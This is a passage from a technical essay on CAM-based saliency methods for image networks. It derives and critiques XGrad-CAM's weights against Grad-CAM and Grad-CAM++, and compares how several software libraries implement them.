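$$S^c = \sum_i\left(\sum_j \frac{\partial S^c}{\partial v_j}\frac{\partial v_j}{\partial u_i}\right)u_i + \sum_j \frac{\partial S^c}{\partial v_j}\,b_j + E.$$

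By the chain rule, the expression in brackets is $\partial S^c/\partial u_i$, so the identity also holds one layer earlier, with one more set of bias terms. Repeating this step down to the target layer completes the proof. The term $\varepsilon$ is the sum, over all units after the target layer, of each unit's bias times the gradient of the class score at that unit.

As a check, if a single activation $A$ is 2 and the class score is $2\,\text{ReLU}(3A - 1)$, the score is 10. The gradient is 6, so gradient times activation is 12. The bias of −1 has a gradient of 2 and contributes −2, which brings the total to 10.

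Srinivas and Fleuret published the same identity a year earlier in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019), using the input image instead of the feature maps. Their shorter argument starts with a ReLU network without biases. Multiplying its input by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number, and any function with this property equals its gradient times its input. The argument extends to networks with biases by counting each bias as one more input.

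But Srinivas and Fleuret use the identity to argue that biases should *not* be ignored. Every neuron in a deep network has a bias, so the effect of leaving them out compounds, whereas leaving out the single bias in a linear model seems harmless. They also count the fixed shifts in batch normalization layers as biases, and found that these are often much larger than the ordinary ones. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a review, describes a model that classified more than 30% of CIFAR-100 test images correctly from the bias term alone. Guessing among the dataset's 100 classes would get about 1% right.

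### From the identity to the weight

The identity also holds after zeroing channel $k$, although the gradients of the other channels may then change. Subtracting the two versions gives the drop in the class score:

$$S^c - S^c_{\setminus k} = \sum_{i,j} g^k_{ij}A^k_{ij} + \zeta_k.$$

The term $\zeta_k$ collects the side effects of removing the channel. If $g^{l}_{ij\setminus k}$ is the gradient in another channel $l$ after the removal, and $\varepsilon_{\setminus k}$ is the new bias term, then

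$$\zeta_k = \sum_{l\neq k}\sum_{i,j}\left(g^l_{ij} - g^l_{ij\setminus k}\right)A^l_{ij} + \varepsilon - \varepsilon_{\setminus k}.$$

If removing the channel doesn't switch any ReLU on or off, or change which activation a pooling layer selects, then $\zeta_k$ is zero. Substituting both results into the objective gives

$$\phi(w) = \sum_k\Big|\sum_{i,j} g^k_{ij}A^k_{ij} - w_kT_k + \zeta_k\Big| + \Big|\sum_k\Big(\sum_{i,j} g^k_{ij}A^k_{ij} - w_kT_k\Big) + \varepsilon\Big|.$$

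Fu and colleagues drop $\zeta_k$ and $\varepsilon$ because neither has a direct relationship to a channel's weight. The objective is then zero if, for every channel,

$$w_kT_k = \sum_{i,j} g^k_{ij}A^k_{ij},$$

and dividing by $T_k$ gives the XGrad-CAM rule. If a channel is zero everywhere, the formula is 0/0, but any weight will do because the channel adds nothing to the heatmap.

The sum on the right is a linear estimate of how far the score would fall if channel $k$ were set to zero. XGrad-CAM therefore estimates the score drop for every channel from one set of gradients, without removing any channel.

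For a numerical example, take the face channel from before, whose gradients cancelled in Grad-CAM:

$$A^1 = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad g^1 = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & -2 \\ -1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The total activation is 4, so the top-left gradient counts for 3/4, the top-right one for 1/4, and the bottom two for nothing:

$$w_1 = \tfrac34\cdot 4 + \tfrac14\cdot(-2) = 2.5.$$

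The channel's total in the heatmap is $2.5\cdot4 = 10$, which equals its contribution to the class score of 11. The fur channel has a gradient of 0.25 everywhere, so its weight is 0.25 and its total is 1. Both axioms hold exactly because this network is linear after the target layer and has no bias.

In general, the two rules differ by

$$w_k^{\text{XGrad-CAM}} - w_k^{\text{Grad-CAM}} = \frac{\text{covariance of } A^k \text{ and } g^k}{\text{average of } A^k},$$

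where the covariance runs over the positions of the channel. They agree if the gradient is unrelated to the activation. XGrad-CAM's weight is higher if the gradients tend to be larger where the channel is more active.

XGrad-CAM's weight can also change when the gradients stay the same. Suppose the face moves to the right, so that the top row of the feature map becomes 1 and 3. The weight is now $\tfrac14\cdot4 + \tfrac34\cdot(-2) = -0.5$. A negative weight is reasonable here because a face on the right lowers the score in this network. Grad-CAM's weight is 0 in both cases.

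But Srinivas and Fleuret describe a competing requirement, that the explanation stay the same as long as the network applies the same linear function. They prove that no heatmap method can always meet this requirement and also produce heatmaps with enough information to recover the class score, so no set of axioms can include every property one might want.

### How small are the dropped terms?

Fu and colleagues measured both terms on 1,000 images in the last spatial layers of AlexNet, VGG-16, VGG-19, Inception-V3 and ResNet-101, using each network's top predicted class. They compared the sum of $|\zeta_k|$ over all channels with the sum of the absolute score drops, and $\varepsilon$ with the class score. The average ratios were small in all five networks.

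Inception-V3 and ResNet-101 are GAP networks, so their score is linear in the last feature maps. This makes $\zeta_k$ exactly zero and leaves a single bias in $\varepsilon$, so the result for these two networks mostly follows from their architecture. The results for AlexNet and the two VGG networks are more informative.

Fu and colleagues note that even when the total of $\zeta_k$ over all channels is small, a single channel's $\zeta_k$ can be large compared with the score drop from removing that channel. They say this usually happens when the drop is very small, and that $\zeta_k$ then has little influence on the heatmap.

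*Axiom-based Grad-CAM* reports that the terms are large in shallow layers, and shows this for $\varepsilon$ layer by layer in VGG-16. This is expected for $\varepsilon$, because its formula includes the biases after the target layer, and an earlier layer has more of them. The derivation therefore supports XGrad-CAM only in deep layers. In an early layer, XGrad-CAM's formula still produces weights, but they may have little to do with either axiom.

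Either term can matter even in a small network. In the two-channel example, where the score is the smaller of 1 and 3, the gradients are 1 and 0, so XGrad-CAM gives the first channel a total of 1 and the second a total of 0. But removing the second channel lowers the score by 1, and $\zeta_2$ is this difference of 1.

Sundararajan and colleagues give an example with one input, $f(x) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1-x)$. It rises from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=1$ and then stays flat, so the gradient at $x=2$ is zero. If $x$ were a channel, XGrad-CAM would violate even the weaker sensitivity axiom here, because it would give $x$ a weight of zero even though removing it would lower the score from 1 to 0.

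### The axiom test

Fu and colleagues then tested how closely four methods satisfy the axioms, using the last spatial layer of VGG-16 and the ImageNet validation set. For each image, the sensitivity error is

$$\frac{\sum_k\left|S^c - S^c_{\setminus k} - w_kT_k\right|}{\sum_k\left|S^c - S^c_{\setminus k}\right|},$$

and the conservation error is

$$\frac{\left|S^c - \sum_k w_kT_k\right|}{\left|S^c\right|}.$$

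The table gives the averages over all images. For comparison, I have added a blank heatmap, which sets every weight to zero and so has an error of exactly 1 on both measures.

| Method | Sensitivity error | Conservation error |
|---|---|---|
| Ablation-CAM | 0 | 0.145 |
| XGrad-CAM | 0.085 | 0.051 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.313 | 0.303 |
| Blank heatmap | 1 | 1 |
| Grad-CAM++ | far above 1 | far above 1 |

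XGrad-CAM satisfies both axioms much better than Grad-CAM, but this is hardly an independent test because its formula is derived from them. With XGrad-CAM's weights, the sensitivity violation for a channel is exactly $|\zeta_k|$ and the conservation violation is exactly $|\varepsilon|$, so the figures of 0.085 and 0.051 measure the terms that the derivation dropped. They show that the approximation is good in this layer, but not that the axioms lead to better explanations.

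Ablation-CAM has no sensitivity error because it directly measures the drop in class score when a channel is removed. Its conservation error is 0.145, meaning that the sum of these drops differs from the class score by 14.5% on average. XGrad-CAM's two errors add up to slightly less, 0.136, even though Ablation-CAM minimizes the original objective on every image. XGrad-CAM can have the lower total only because the test divides the two violations by different quantities.

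### How much of the result is scale?

Fu and colleagues conclude that Grad-CAM++ breaks both axioms, and suggest this may help explain why people found it hard to tell which class its heatmaps highlighted. But errors far above 1 can arise simply because Grad-CAM++ sums gradients over positions, while Grad-CAM averages them.

Lerma and Lucas measured pixel coefficients close to 1/2 in VGG-16, so the Grad-CAM++ weight is about $Z/2$ times the positive-gradient Grad-CAM weight. This factor is 98 on a 14 × 14 feature map. Fu and colleagues don't give the size of their "last spatial layer", but if it was the 7 × 7 output of the final pooling layer, the factor would be 24.5. In either case, rescaling the heatmap for display removes the factor.

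The axiom test doesn't rescale anything, so multiplying all of a method's weights by a positive constant can change its errors but not the finished heatmap. If a method satisfied both axioms perfectly, multiplying its weights by 98 would raise both errors from 0 to 97. The original CAM would fail in the same way. On a GAP network with 14 × 14 feature maps and no bias, its weights are 196 times too large for conservation, so its error would be 195. Fu and colleagues write in their appendix that this constant "makes no difference for visualization".

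Shrinking all the weights towards zero brings both errors towards 1, the value for a blank heatmap. Any excess above 1 in either error therefore comes from the scale of the weights, and a suitable scale for each image would remove it.

The sensitivity error that remains after rescaling could still be a real fault. Grad-CAM++ never gives a channel a negative weight when the activations are non-negative. If removing a dog-muzzle channel raises the score for "cat", sensitivity requires a negative total for that channel, which Grad-CAM++ can't provide at any positive scale. Unlike the size of the weights, this would also explain poor class discrimination. One could measure the remaining error by choosing the best scale for each method and image before calculating sensitivity error, but Fu and colleagues don't report such a test.

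The same caution applies to Grad-CAM. If all its channel totals were 30% too small, both errors would be about 0.3, close to the reported 0.313 and 0.303, yet its finished heatmap would be perfect by the sensitivity standard. The similar errors don't prove that this happened, but the test can't rule out that a good part of XGrad-CAM's lead also comes from scale.

### Is zeroing a channel a fair test?

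Removing one channel at a time can miss channels that duplicate each other. Suppose two channels both respond to dog faces, and the class score is

$$S^c = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - A^1 - A^2),$$

with both activations equal to 1. The score is 1. Removing either channel leaves it at 1, because the other is enough, but removing both lowers it to 0. Sensitivity therefore requires both channels to have a total of zero, which produces a blank heatmap for a score that depends entirely on them. XGrad-CAM gives the same blank heatmap, since both gradients are zero. It satisfies sensitivity perfectly here and fails conservation completely.

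In the earlier example, where the network needed both channels, the drops in score added up to twice the score itself. So zeroing channels one at a time gives too little credit to channels that can substitute for each other and too much to channels that work only together.

Ancona and colleagues found a related pattern when they removed features, such as pixels, from the inputs to several image and text classifiers. Removing one feature at a time was better for identifying the few most important ones. But as they removed more features together, the individual effects predicted the combined effect steadily less well.

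Sundararajan and colleagues also point out that removing part of an image may lower the score simply because the altered image is unlike anything in the training data. Zeroing a channel is less drastic in one respect, because ReLU channels are often zero at many positions. Still, strong responses from the dog-fur and dog-ear channels with none from the face channel may be a combination that no training image produces.

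The score drop still measures the effect of removing this channel alone. But it isn't self-evident that a channel's brightness should equal that drop, although the word "axiom" suggests it is.

### Does conservation survive the final ReLU?

Conservation applies to the weighted sum before the final ReLU. If that sum is negative at any position, the ReLU raises the total, as in the first worked example. Negative values are probably common in practice, since removing the final ReLU made Grad-CAM's localization much worse.

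Rescaling then removes whatever is left of conservation, which weakens conservation as a reason to prefer one set of weights. If the weights' total has the same sign as the class score, multiplying them by the right positive number satisfies conservation exactly without changing the displayed heatmap. Only sensitivity restricts the ratios between the weights, and those ratios determine what people see.

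### Totals without locations

Both axioms are equations in $w_kT_k$, a single total for each channel, so they don't constrain how that total is distributed across the image. If a channel's total is 10, the axioms hold whether all of it falls on the dog's face, all of it falls in a corner of the sky, or it is spread evenly.

XGrad-CAM distributes each channel's total across positions in proportion to the activations because it uses the shared CAM formula, which Fu and colleagues take as given. HiResCAM, by Draelos and Carin, instead multiplies gradient and activation at each position. Its total for a channel is $\sum_{i,j} g^k_{ij}A^k_{ij}$, the same as XGrad-CAM's, so it would get the same errors of 0.085 and 0.051 in the axiom test.

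The maps can nevertheless differ. In the example with the face and fur channels, both add up to the class score of 11:

| Position | HiResCAM | XGrad-CAM |
|---|---|---|
| Top left | 12 | 7.5 |
| Top right | −1.75 | 2.75 |
| Bottom left | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Bottom right | 0.5 | 0.5 |

In this network, HiResCAM's values are the actual contributions to the score. XGrad-CAM corrects Grad-CAM's worst mistake by making the top-left cell the brightest instead of the darkest. But it also makes the top-right cell, which lowers the score, the second brightest.

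An even clearer failure is possible in a network that ignores part of the image, like the one that Taimeskhanov and colleagues built. Suppose a channel has an activation of 1 at a position that the network uses, with a gradient of 1, and an activation of 3 at a position that it ignores, with a gradient of 0. XGrad-CAM's weight is

$$w_k = \frac{1\cdot1 + 3\cdot0}{1+3} = \frac14.$$

The heatmap is 0.25 at the first position and 0.75 at the second. If this channel alone determines the score and there is no bias, the score is 1, the heatmap adds up to 1, and removing the channel lowers the score by 1. Both axioms hold exactly, yet three-quarters of the heatmap's total is at the second position, which can't affect the score.

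HiResCAM would put all of it at the first position, because it multiplies the 3 by a gradient of zero. For networks with several fully connected layers, such as VGG-16, Draelos and Carin don't claim that HiResCAM always finds the right places either. They know of no gradient-based method that guarantees this for every convolutional network.

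## On which networks and in which software do the weights differ?

Grad-CAM and XGrad-CAM give the same heatmap on the last layer of a ResNet, but not in general on VGG-16. The weights can also differ between programs that use the same method name. To compare the methods, it helps to write each rule as Grad-CAM's weight plus a correction.

### Corrections to the mean gradient

Let $\bar g_k$ be the mean of channel $k$'s gradient map, which is Grad-CAM's weight, and let $\bar A_k$ be the channel's mean activation. The covariance of the two grids is

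$$\text{Cov}(A^k, g^k) = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\left(A^k_{ij} - \bar A_k\right)\left(g^k_{ij} - \bar g_k\right) = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} A^k_{ij}\,g^k_{ij} - \bar A_k\,\bar g_k.$$

XGrad-CAM divides the sum of activation times gradient by the sum of the activations. Dividing both sums by $Z$ and substituting the covariance gives

$$w_k^{\text{XGrad-CAM}} = \frac{\text{Cov}(A^k,g^k) + \bar A_k\,\bar g_k}{\bar A_k} = \bar g_k + \frac{\text{Cov}(A^k,g^k)}{\bar A_k}.$$

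For positive-gradient Grad-CAM, note that $\text{ReLU}(g) = g + \text{ReLU}(-g)$ for any number $g$. Averaging over the channel gives

$$w_k^{\text{positive}} = \bar g_k + \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\text{ReLU}\!\left(-g^k_{ij}\right).$$

The correction is the mean size of the negative gradients, counting the other positions as zero.

XGrad-CAM's correction can be positive or negative. It equals $\rho\,\sigma_g\,\sigma_A/\bar A_k$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between activations and gradients, and $\sigma_A$ and $\sigma_g$ are their standard deviations over the channel. The correction is large when the gradients vary a lot and correlate strongly with the activations, and the channel is active at only a few positions. For a channel with the same activation at $n$ positions and zero elsewhere, $\sigma_A/\bar A_k$ is $\sqrt{Z/n - 1}$. On a 14 × 14 grid, this ratio is 1 for a channel active at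 half the positions and about 8 for a channel active at three positions.

The correction in positive-gradient Grad-CAM is never negative and doesn't depend on where the channel is active. It is large when the channel has many negative gradients or a few strongly negative ones. The resulting weight is exactly halfway between Grad-CAM's weight and the mean absolute gradient, which Selvaraju and colleagues tried as a variant.

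For the face channel whose gradients cancel, the mean gradient is 0, so each weight equals its correction, which is 2.5 for XGrad-CAM and 1 for positive-gradient Grad-CAM. Moving the face to the right changes the XGrad-CAM weight to −0.5 and leaves the other unchanged.

In the footprint example, a channel active at $n$ of 80 positions has a mean gradient of $n/80$ and a covariance correction of $1 - n/80$. These sum to 1, so XGrad-CAM gives all three channels a weight of 1. Positive-gradient Grad-CAM keeps Grad-CAM's unequal weights because there are no negative gradients. The covariance corrects for footprint, but Grad-CAM++ doesn't use it. When Grad-CAM++'s pixel coefficients are close to 1/2, as they usually are in VGG-16, it mostly corrects for negative gradients.

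### Networks that end in average pooling

On the last feature maps of a GAP network such as ResNet-101, every gradient in a channel is $v/Z$, where $v$ is the linear layer's weight from that channel to the class and $Z$ is the number of positions in the map. Because the gradient is constant within a channel, its covariance with the activations is zero, and so is XGrad-CAM's correction. XGrad-CAM therefore matches Grad-CAM and CAM there, as Fu and colleagues prove.

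Positive-gradient Grad-CAM gives the same weight, $v/Z$, to channels with a positive $v$. If $v$ is negative, the method's correction exactly cancels the mean gradient and the weight is zero. The weight is therefore $\text{ReLU}(v)/Z$, which is CAM without the channels that count against the class.

Grad-CAM++ differs from all of these. If $m$ is the channel's mean activation, the product $g^k_{ij}T_k$ is $vm$ at every position, and adding up $Z$ identical terms gives

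$$w_k = Z\cdot\frac{1}{2+vm}\cdot\text{ReLU}\!\left(\frac{v}{Z}\right) = \frac{\text{ReLU}(v)}{2+vm}.$$

This weight stays below $1/m$ however large $v$ becomes, so a strongly active channel can't get a large weight. The order of the channels can even reverse. A channel with $v = 4$ and $m = 5$ gets a weight of 0.18, while a channel with $v = 1$ and $m = 0.1$ gets 0.48.

Such reversals occur only when $vm$, the channel's contribution to the class score, is large. If a ResNet-50 spreads its score over most of its final channels, each contribution is too small to cause a reversal, and Grad-CAM++ is almost the same as positive-gradient Grad-CAM. The practical choice for most channels in this layer is then whether to keep or drop negative weights.

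Grad-CAM and XGrad-CAM also agree on some networks that CAM can't handle. A channel's gradient is the same at every position whenever the channel affects the score only through its average, even if several nonlinear layers follow the averaging. But the agreement holds only for the feature maps that go directly into the average. One block earlier, convolutions and ReLUs lie between the target layer and the average, so the gradients generally vary by position.

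A benchmark that runs Grad-CAM and XGrad-CAM on the last layer of a ResNet therefore can't show which has better weights. Any gap in the results must come from something else, such as different target layers or a bug in the code. Fu and colleagues ran their comparisons on VGG-16, where the two methods can differ.

### VGG-16

VGG-16 passes its final 7 × 7 grids to a fully connected layer of 4,096 units. If $W_{h,kij}$ is the weight from position $(i,j)$ of channel $k$ to unit $h$, and $\delta_h$ is the derivative of the class score with respect to that unit's value before its ReLU, then

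$$g^k_{ij} = \sum_h \delta_h\,W_{h,kij}.$$

Training sets the weights for the top-left position separately from those for the centre, so the gradients at the two positions need not be equal. The covariances are generally not zero here, so XGrad-CAM differs from Grad-CAM.

The results of Fu and colleagues' axiom test put bounds on the size of this departure. For one image, the two heatmaps' totals before the final ReLU differ by

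$$Z\sum_k \text{Cov}(A^k, g^k).$$

In VGG-16, the total differed from the class score by an average of 30.3% of that score for Grad-CAM and 5.1% for XGrad-CAM. By the triangle inequality, the gap between the two totals must average between 25.2% and 35.4% of the score. This gap is the sum of the covariance terms, which is zero in a GAP network. Some of the gap may come from a factor common to all channels, which rescaling would remove.

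In VGG-16, the weights also depend on whether the target layer comes before or after the last max-pooling layer. Max pooling passes each gradient back to one position in a 2 × 2 block, so the sum of a channel's gradients is the same on both sides. Grad-CAM divides that sum by 196 before the pooling layer and by 49 after it, so every weight is four times as large after the layer and the ratios between weights stay the same.

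Pooling can change the ratios between XGrad-CAM's channel weights because it preserves each channel's sum of gradient times activation but can change its total activation. Suppose one channel has a single active position in each active pooling block, and another has four equally active positions in each. Pooling leaves the first channel's total activation unchanged and divides the second's by four. If the two channels have equal weights after pooling, the first has four times the weight of the second before it. XGrad-CAM can therefore give different relative channel weights at the end of VGG-16, depending on whether it is applied before or after the last pooling layer.

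### Activations below zero

Many newer networks use GELU or SiLU instead of ReLU. Both are smooth functions that dip slightly below zero for negative inputs, with minimums of about −0.17 for GELU and −0.28 for SiLU. This affects XGrad-CAM in two ways.

First, the identity behind its derivation fails. In a ReLU network, the class score is the sum of gradient times activation plus a bias term, because a ReLU's output always equals its derivative times its input. SiLU multiplies its input $x$ by the logistic function $\sigma(x)$, and its derivative times its input is

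$$x\,\sigma(x) + x^2\,\sigma(x)\big(1-\sigma(x)\big).$$

The second term is an error that no bias accounts for. At $x = 1$, the output is 0.73 but the derivative times the input is 0.93, which is 27% too high. Each SiLU after the target layer can add such an error. If only average pooling and a linear layer follow the target layer, the identity still holds, even though the feature maps come from a SiLU.

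The other difficulty is in XGrad-CAM's denominator. With negative activations, the total can be close to zero while individual activations are not. Take four positions with these values:

| Position | Gradient | Activation, case 1 | XGrad-CAM's map, case 1 | Activation, case 2 | XGrad-CAM's map, case 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 6.25 | 0.25 | −6.25 |
| 2 | 0 | −0.15 | −3.75 | −0.15 | 3.75 |
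| 3 | 0 | −0.05 | −1.25 | −0.06 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 0 | −0.04 | −1 | −0.05 | 1.25 |

The activations add up to 0.01 in the first case and −0.01 in the second, because two of them changed by 0.01 each, at positions where the gradient is zero. This changes XGrad-CAM's weight from 25 to −25, while Grad-CAM's weight is 0.25 in both cases. After the final ReLU, XGrad-CAM's map is bright only at position 1 in the first case and everywhere except position 1 in the second.

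XGrad-CAM's weight is no longer a true average here because some gradients have negative coefficients, and it can lie far outside the range of the gradients. This doesn't happen on a GAP network, where every gradient is $v/Z$. The total activation cancels, so the weight is also $v/Z$ as long as that total isn't zero.

Grad-CAM++ has a similar weak point where $g^k_{ij}T_k$ is close to −2, which can happen with positive gradients if the total is negative. On a GAP network with GELU activations, the mean activation can't be below −0.17, so $v$ would have to be at least about 12, which is unusually large for a linear weight. Vision transformers have no such lower bound if the target layer's activations are sums of several branches or the output of a normalization step. The pytorch-grad-cam library supports vision transformers, and its package page, *Advanced AI explainability for PyTorch*, lists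 tests on them as well as on convolutional networks.

Negative activations can occur in VGG-16 too. Fu and colleagues assume that the target layer's activations have already passed through a ReLU. In PyTorch, the framework behind several of these libraries, a convolution and its ReLU are usually separate modules, so a user who selects the convolution by name may get activations from before the ReLU.

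### Three versions of Grad-CAM++

Chattopadhyay and colleagues released code for VGG-16 in TensorFlow 1.3 and don't guarantee that it works with other versions. Other programmers have since written their own implementations of the method, and three of these each compute a different weight.

A tutorial notebook, *4.3 Grad CAM PP.ipynb*, follows the published closed form. It uses the gradient of the class score to calculate each pixel coefficient as $1/(2 + g^k_{ij}T_k)$, then multiplies the unnormalized coefficients by the positive gradients of $\exp(S^c)$.

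tf-keras-vis, a library for TensorFlow, adds a step. In its *Source code for tf_keras_vis.gradcam_plus_plus*, the program computes the closed form and then divides each coefficient by the sum of the channel's coefficients, so that they add up to 1. Where the gradient is the same at every position that has one, this turns the Grad-CAM++ weight into an ordinary average. In the footprint example, all three channels get a weight of 1, which is what Chattopadhyay and colleagues wanted but their closed form doesn't deliver. On a GAP network, the result is exactly positive-gradient Grad-CAM.

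TorchCAM, a library for PyTorch, appears to lose the denominator altogether. The program first stores $g^2$ as the coefficient. It then selects the positions with a non-zero gradient and divides the selected values by the denominator in place. But in PyTorch, selecting values with a mask creates a copy, so the division changes the copy and leaves the stored coefficients as they were. The weight that results is

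$$w_k = \sum_{i,j}\text{ReLU}\!\left(g^k_{ij}\right)^3.$$

Cubing the gradients favours the channels with the largest gradients. TorchCAM's code for Smooth Grad-CAM++, which averages over several noisy copies of the image, uses ordinary division and avoids this fault.

The table applies the three versions to two earlier examples: the footprint example with gradients of 1, and the GAP network whose face and fur channels have CAM weights of 2 and 1. The last column gives the brightness, after rescaling, of the bottom-right cell, where the fur is. In CAM's heatmap, this brightness is 0.20.

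| Version of Grad-CAM++ | Weights for footprints 15, 4 and 2 | Weights for face and fur | Brightness of the fur cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published closed form | 1.8 : 1.3 : 1 | 1.5 : 1 | 0.29 |
| tf-keras-vis | 1 : 1 : 1 | 2 : 1 | 0.20 |
| TorchCAM | 7.5 : 2 : 1 | 8 : 1 | 0.04 |

TorchCAM's version makes no correction for footprint in this example, and it exaggerates the difference between face and fur that the closed form reduces.

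Even if the division worked, TorchCAM's denominator would differ from the one in the published closed form. TorchCAM's contains the sum of $A^k_{ab}(g^k_{ab})^3$ over all positions, whereas the closed form multiplies the channel's total activation by the cube of the gradient at the position being weighted. The two agree if the gradient is constant across positions. For the face channel, they would give the top-left position coefficients of 0.074 and 0.056, respectively.

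The normalization in tf-keras-vis does not protect against outliers. It divides by a sum that includes the rare huge coefficients at negative gradients, which the ReLU would otherwise make harmless. Suppose the coefficient of −83.78 that Lerma and Lucas found belongs to a channel whose 48 other coefficients are all 1/2. The sum is then about −60 instead of 24.5, so the channel's weight changes sign and shrinks to about 41% of its normal size.

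Like the notebook, tf-keras-vis includes the factor $\exp(S^c)$ in the gradients it weights. The factor causes problems only if the class score exceeds about 88, because the exponential is then too large for 32-bit arithmetic.

### Small constants in the denominator

XGrad-CAM divides by a channel's total activation, and three implementations add different small constants to this denominator to prevent division by zero. The constant is $10^{-6}$ in Fu and colleagues' own code, $10^{-7}$ in the copy of pytorch-grad-cam at *AURA_CXR / pytorch_grad_cam /xgrad_cam.py*, and $10^{-8}$ in TorchCAM.

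With ReLU activations, these constants are harmless. A channel that is zero everywhere gets a weight of zero instead of 0/0. At a total activation of 0.001, the largest of the three constants, $10^{-6}$, changes the weight by 0.1%, and such a faint channel hardly shows in the heatmap. The constants don't help when positive and negative activations nearly cancel, because even a total of 0.01 is 10,000 times as large as $10^{-6}$.

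The same constant can do much more harm in Grad-CAM++, where the denominator contains squared gradients. With a constant $\eta$, the coefficient becomes

$$\alpha^k_{ij} = \frac{g^2}{2g^2 + g^3\,T_k + \eta}.$$

If $g$ is $10^{-4}$, then $g^2$ is $10^{-8}$, and a constant of $10^{-6}$ dominates the denominator, so the coefficient falls from about 0.5 to about 0.01. The table shows the coefficient for several gradients, assuming that $gT_k$ is negligible.

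| Gradient | No constant | $\eta = 10^{-8}$ | $\eta = 10^{-6}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.498 |
| 0.001 | 0.5 | 0.498 | 0.333 |
| 0.0001 | 0.5 | 0.333 | 0.010 |
| 0.00001 | 0.5 | 0.010 | 0.0001 |

TorchCAM's code specifies a constant of $10^{-8}$ in the division that has no effect. tf-keras-vis avoids the problem by adding 1 to the denominator only where the squared-gradient term is exactly zero. The notebook's form, $1/(2+g^k_{ij}T_k)$, needs no constant when the gradient is zero.

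Gradients this small are plausible. On a GAP network with 7 × 7 feature maps, a channel with a linear weight of 0.02 has a gradient of about 0.0004, and a constant of $10^{-6}$ would reduce its coefficient to 0.12. For a channel with a linear weight of 0.04, the coefficient would be 0.29. Grad-CAM++ would then give the second channel about 4.6 times the weight of the first, whereas CAM would give it twice the weight. Grad-CAM++ is meant to restrain the channels that contribute most, but in this example the constant added to prevent division by zero makes them more dominant.

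### Does "Grad-CAM" keep the negative gradients?

Lerma and Lucas don't identify the programs that use the name "Grad-CAM" for positive-gradient Grad-CAM. Three widely available versions average the gradients with their signs intact: TorchCAM, the Grad-CAM option in Fu and colleagues' code (which builds on pytorch-grad-cam), and a copy of pytorch-grad-cam's own Grad-CAM file.

Users can check whether other software discards negative gradients by running it twice, once on the class score and once on the score multiplied by −1. In true Grad-CAM, the two weights for each channel add up to zero. If the software discards negative gradients, the two weights add up to the channel's mean absolute gradient.

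In tf-keras-vis's Grad-CAM++, a single setting controls both the ReLU on the gradients and the ReLU on the finished map. Turning it off to restore the negative gradients also restores negative values in the heatmap, so comparing heatmaps made with it on and off wouldn't isolate the effect of either change.

### Before or after the softmax

Lerma and Lucas also found programs that use the softmax probability instead of the class score, which is often easier when a third-party model outputs only probabilities.

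On a GAP network, the gradient of the probability is

$$\frac{\partial P^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}} = \frac{P^c}{Z}\Big(v^c_k - \sum_d P^d\,v^d_k\Big),$$

where $v^d_k$ is the linear weight from channel $k$ to class $d$. It is still the same at every position, so Grad-CAM and XGrad-CAM still agree with each other. But they no longer agree with CAM, because the formula subtracts the average linear weight over all classes. Suppose a fur channel supports "dog" and "cat" equally, and the network has only these two classes. CAM's heatmap for "dog" includes the fur, but after the softmax the fur channel's weight is zero. The heatmap then shows why the network preferred "dog" to "cat", and not everything that raised the score for "dog".

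XGrad-CAM's derivation also fails when the class score is taken after the softmax. In a two-class GAP network without biases that assigns a probability of 0.99 to "dog", the sum of gradient times activation is only 0.045, but conservation requires it to be 0.99.

For Grad-CAM++, the softmax can increase the error caused by a small constant. Suppose the class score's gradient is 0.01 and the competing class's gradient is zero. If the class probability is 0.99, the softmax shrinks the gradient to about 0.0001. With a constant of $10^{-6}$, the coefficient then falls from 0.498 to about 0.01.

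Libraries differ in how much of this they leave to the user:

- **Keras.** The official example, *Grad-CAM class activation visualization*, removes the softmax from the last layer before computing the heatmap. It then prints a value of 9.86 for "African elephant", which can't be a probability.
- **MMAction2.** This toolbox for recognizing actions in video uses the score before the softmax in its *Source code for mmaction.utils.gradcam_utils*.
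- **tf-keras-vis.** The Grad-CAM++ example in the tf-keras-vis README replaces the model's final softmax with a linear function. The user has to request this step.
- **TorchCAM.** The documentation specifies scores before the softmax, but the program uses whatever scores the user passes to it.
- **MONAI.** MONAI, a library for medical imaging, takes the gradient of the model's direct output. The code names this output "logits", a common term for scores before the softmax, but if the model ends in a softmax, the values are probabilities.

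## Does later theory justify any of these weights?

A channel's weight should reflect how much the channel contributes to the class score. In a GAP network this is clear because the score is a sum with one term per channel. In other networks the channels interact, and there is more than one reasonable way to divide the score among them. The Shapley value, a popular choice, gives some support to XGrad-CAM and less to Grad-CAM's plain average. None of the theories below leads to the Grad-CAM++ formula.

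Channel $k$ adds a total of $w_kT_k$ to the heatmap, so dividing its contribution by its total activation $T_k$ gives its weight $w_k$.

### Saturation

All three methods use gradients at a single point, the activations that the image produces. Such a gradient measures what slightly more of a channel would do to the score, which can differ greatly from what the channel already does. Take the one-variable function from before,

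$$S^c = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - A).$$

At an activation of 2, the score has saturated at 1. The channel is responsible for the entire score, but a higher activation would not increase it. Because the gradient is zero, Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++ and XGrad-CAM all give the channel a weight of zero.

This can happen to the class score in VGG-16, where ReLUs follow the target layer, but not in the last layer of a GAP network, where the score's gradients are constant. But the softmax can saturate in any network. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* shows a photograph of an axolotl that ResNet-18 classifies with a probability within $10^{-15}$ of 1. Grad-CAM highlights the animal when it uses gradients of the class score, but not when it uses gradients of the probability.

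### Averaging gradients along a path

Integrated gradients, the method of Sundararajan and colleagues, deals with saturation by averaging the gradient along a path from a baseline to the input. In the example, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and 0 on the second half, so the average is 1/2. Multiplying this by the activation of 2 gives 1, which is exactly the channel's contribution.

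Sattarzadeh, Sudhakar and colleagues (2021), in *Integrated Grad-CAM*, adapt this idea to Grad-CAM. They start from a black image and brighten it gradually until it becomes the actual image. Let $t$ run from 0 (black) to 1 (the full image), and let $A^k(t)$ and $g^k_{ij}(t)$ be the feature maps and gradients at brightness $t$. The heatmap is

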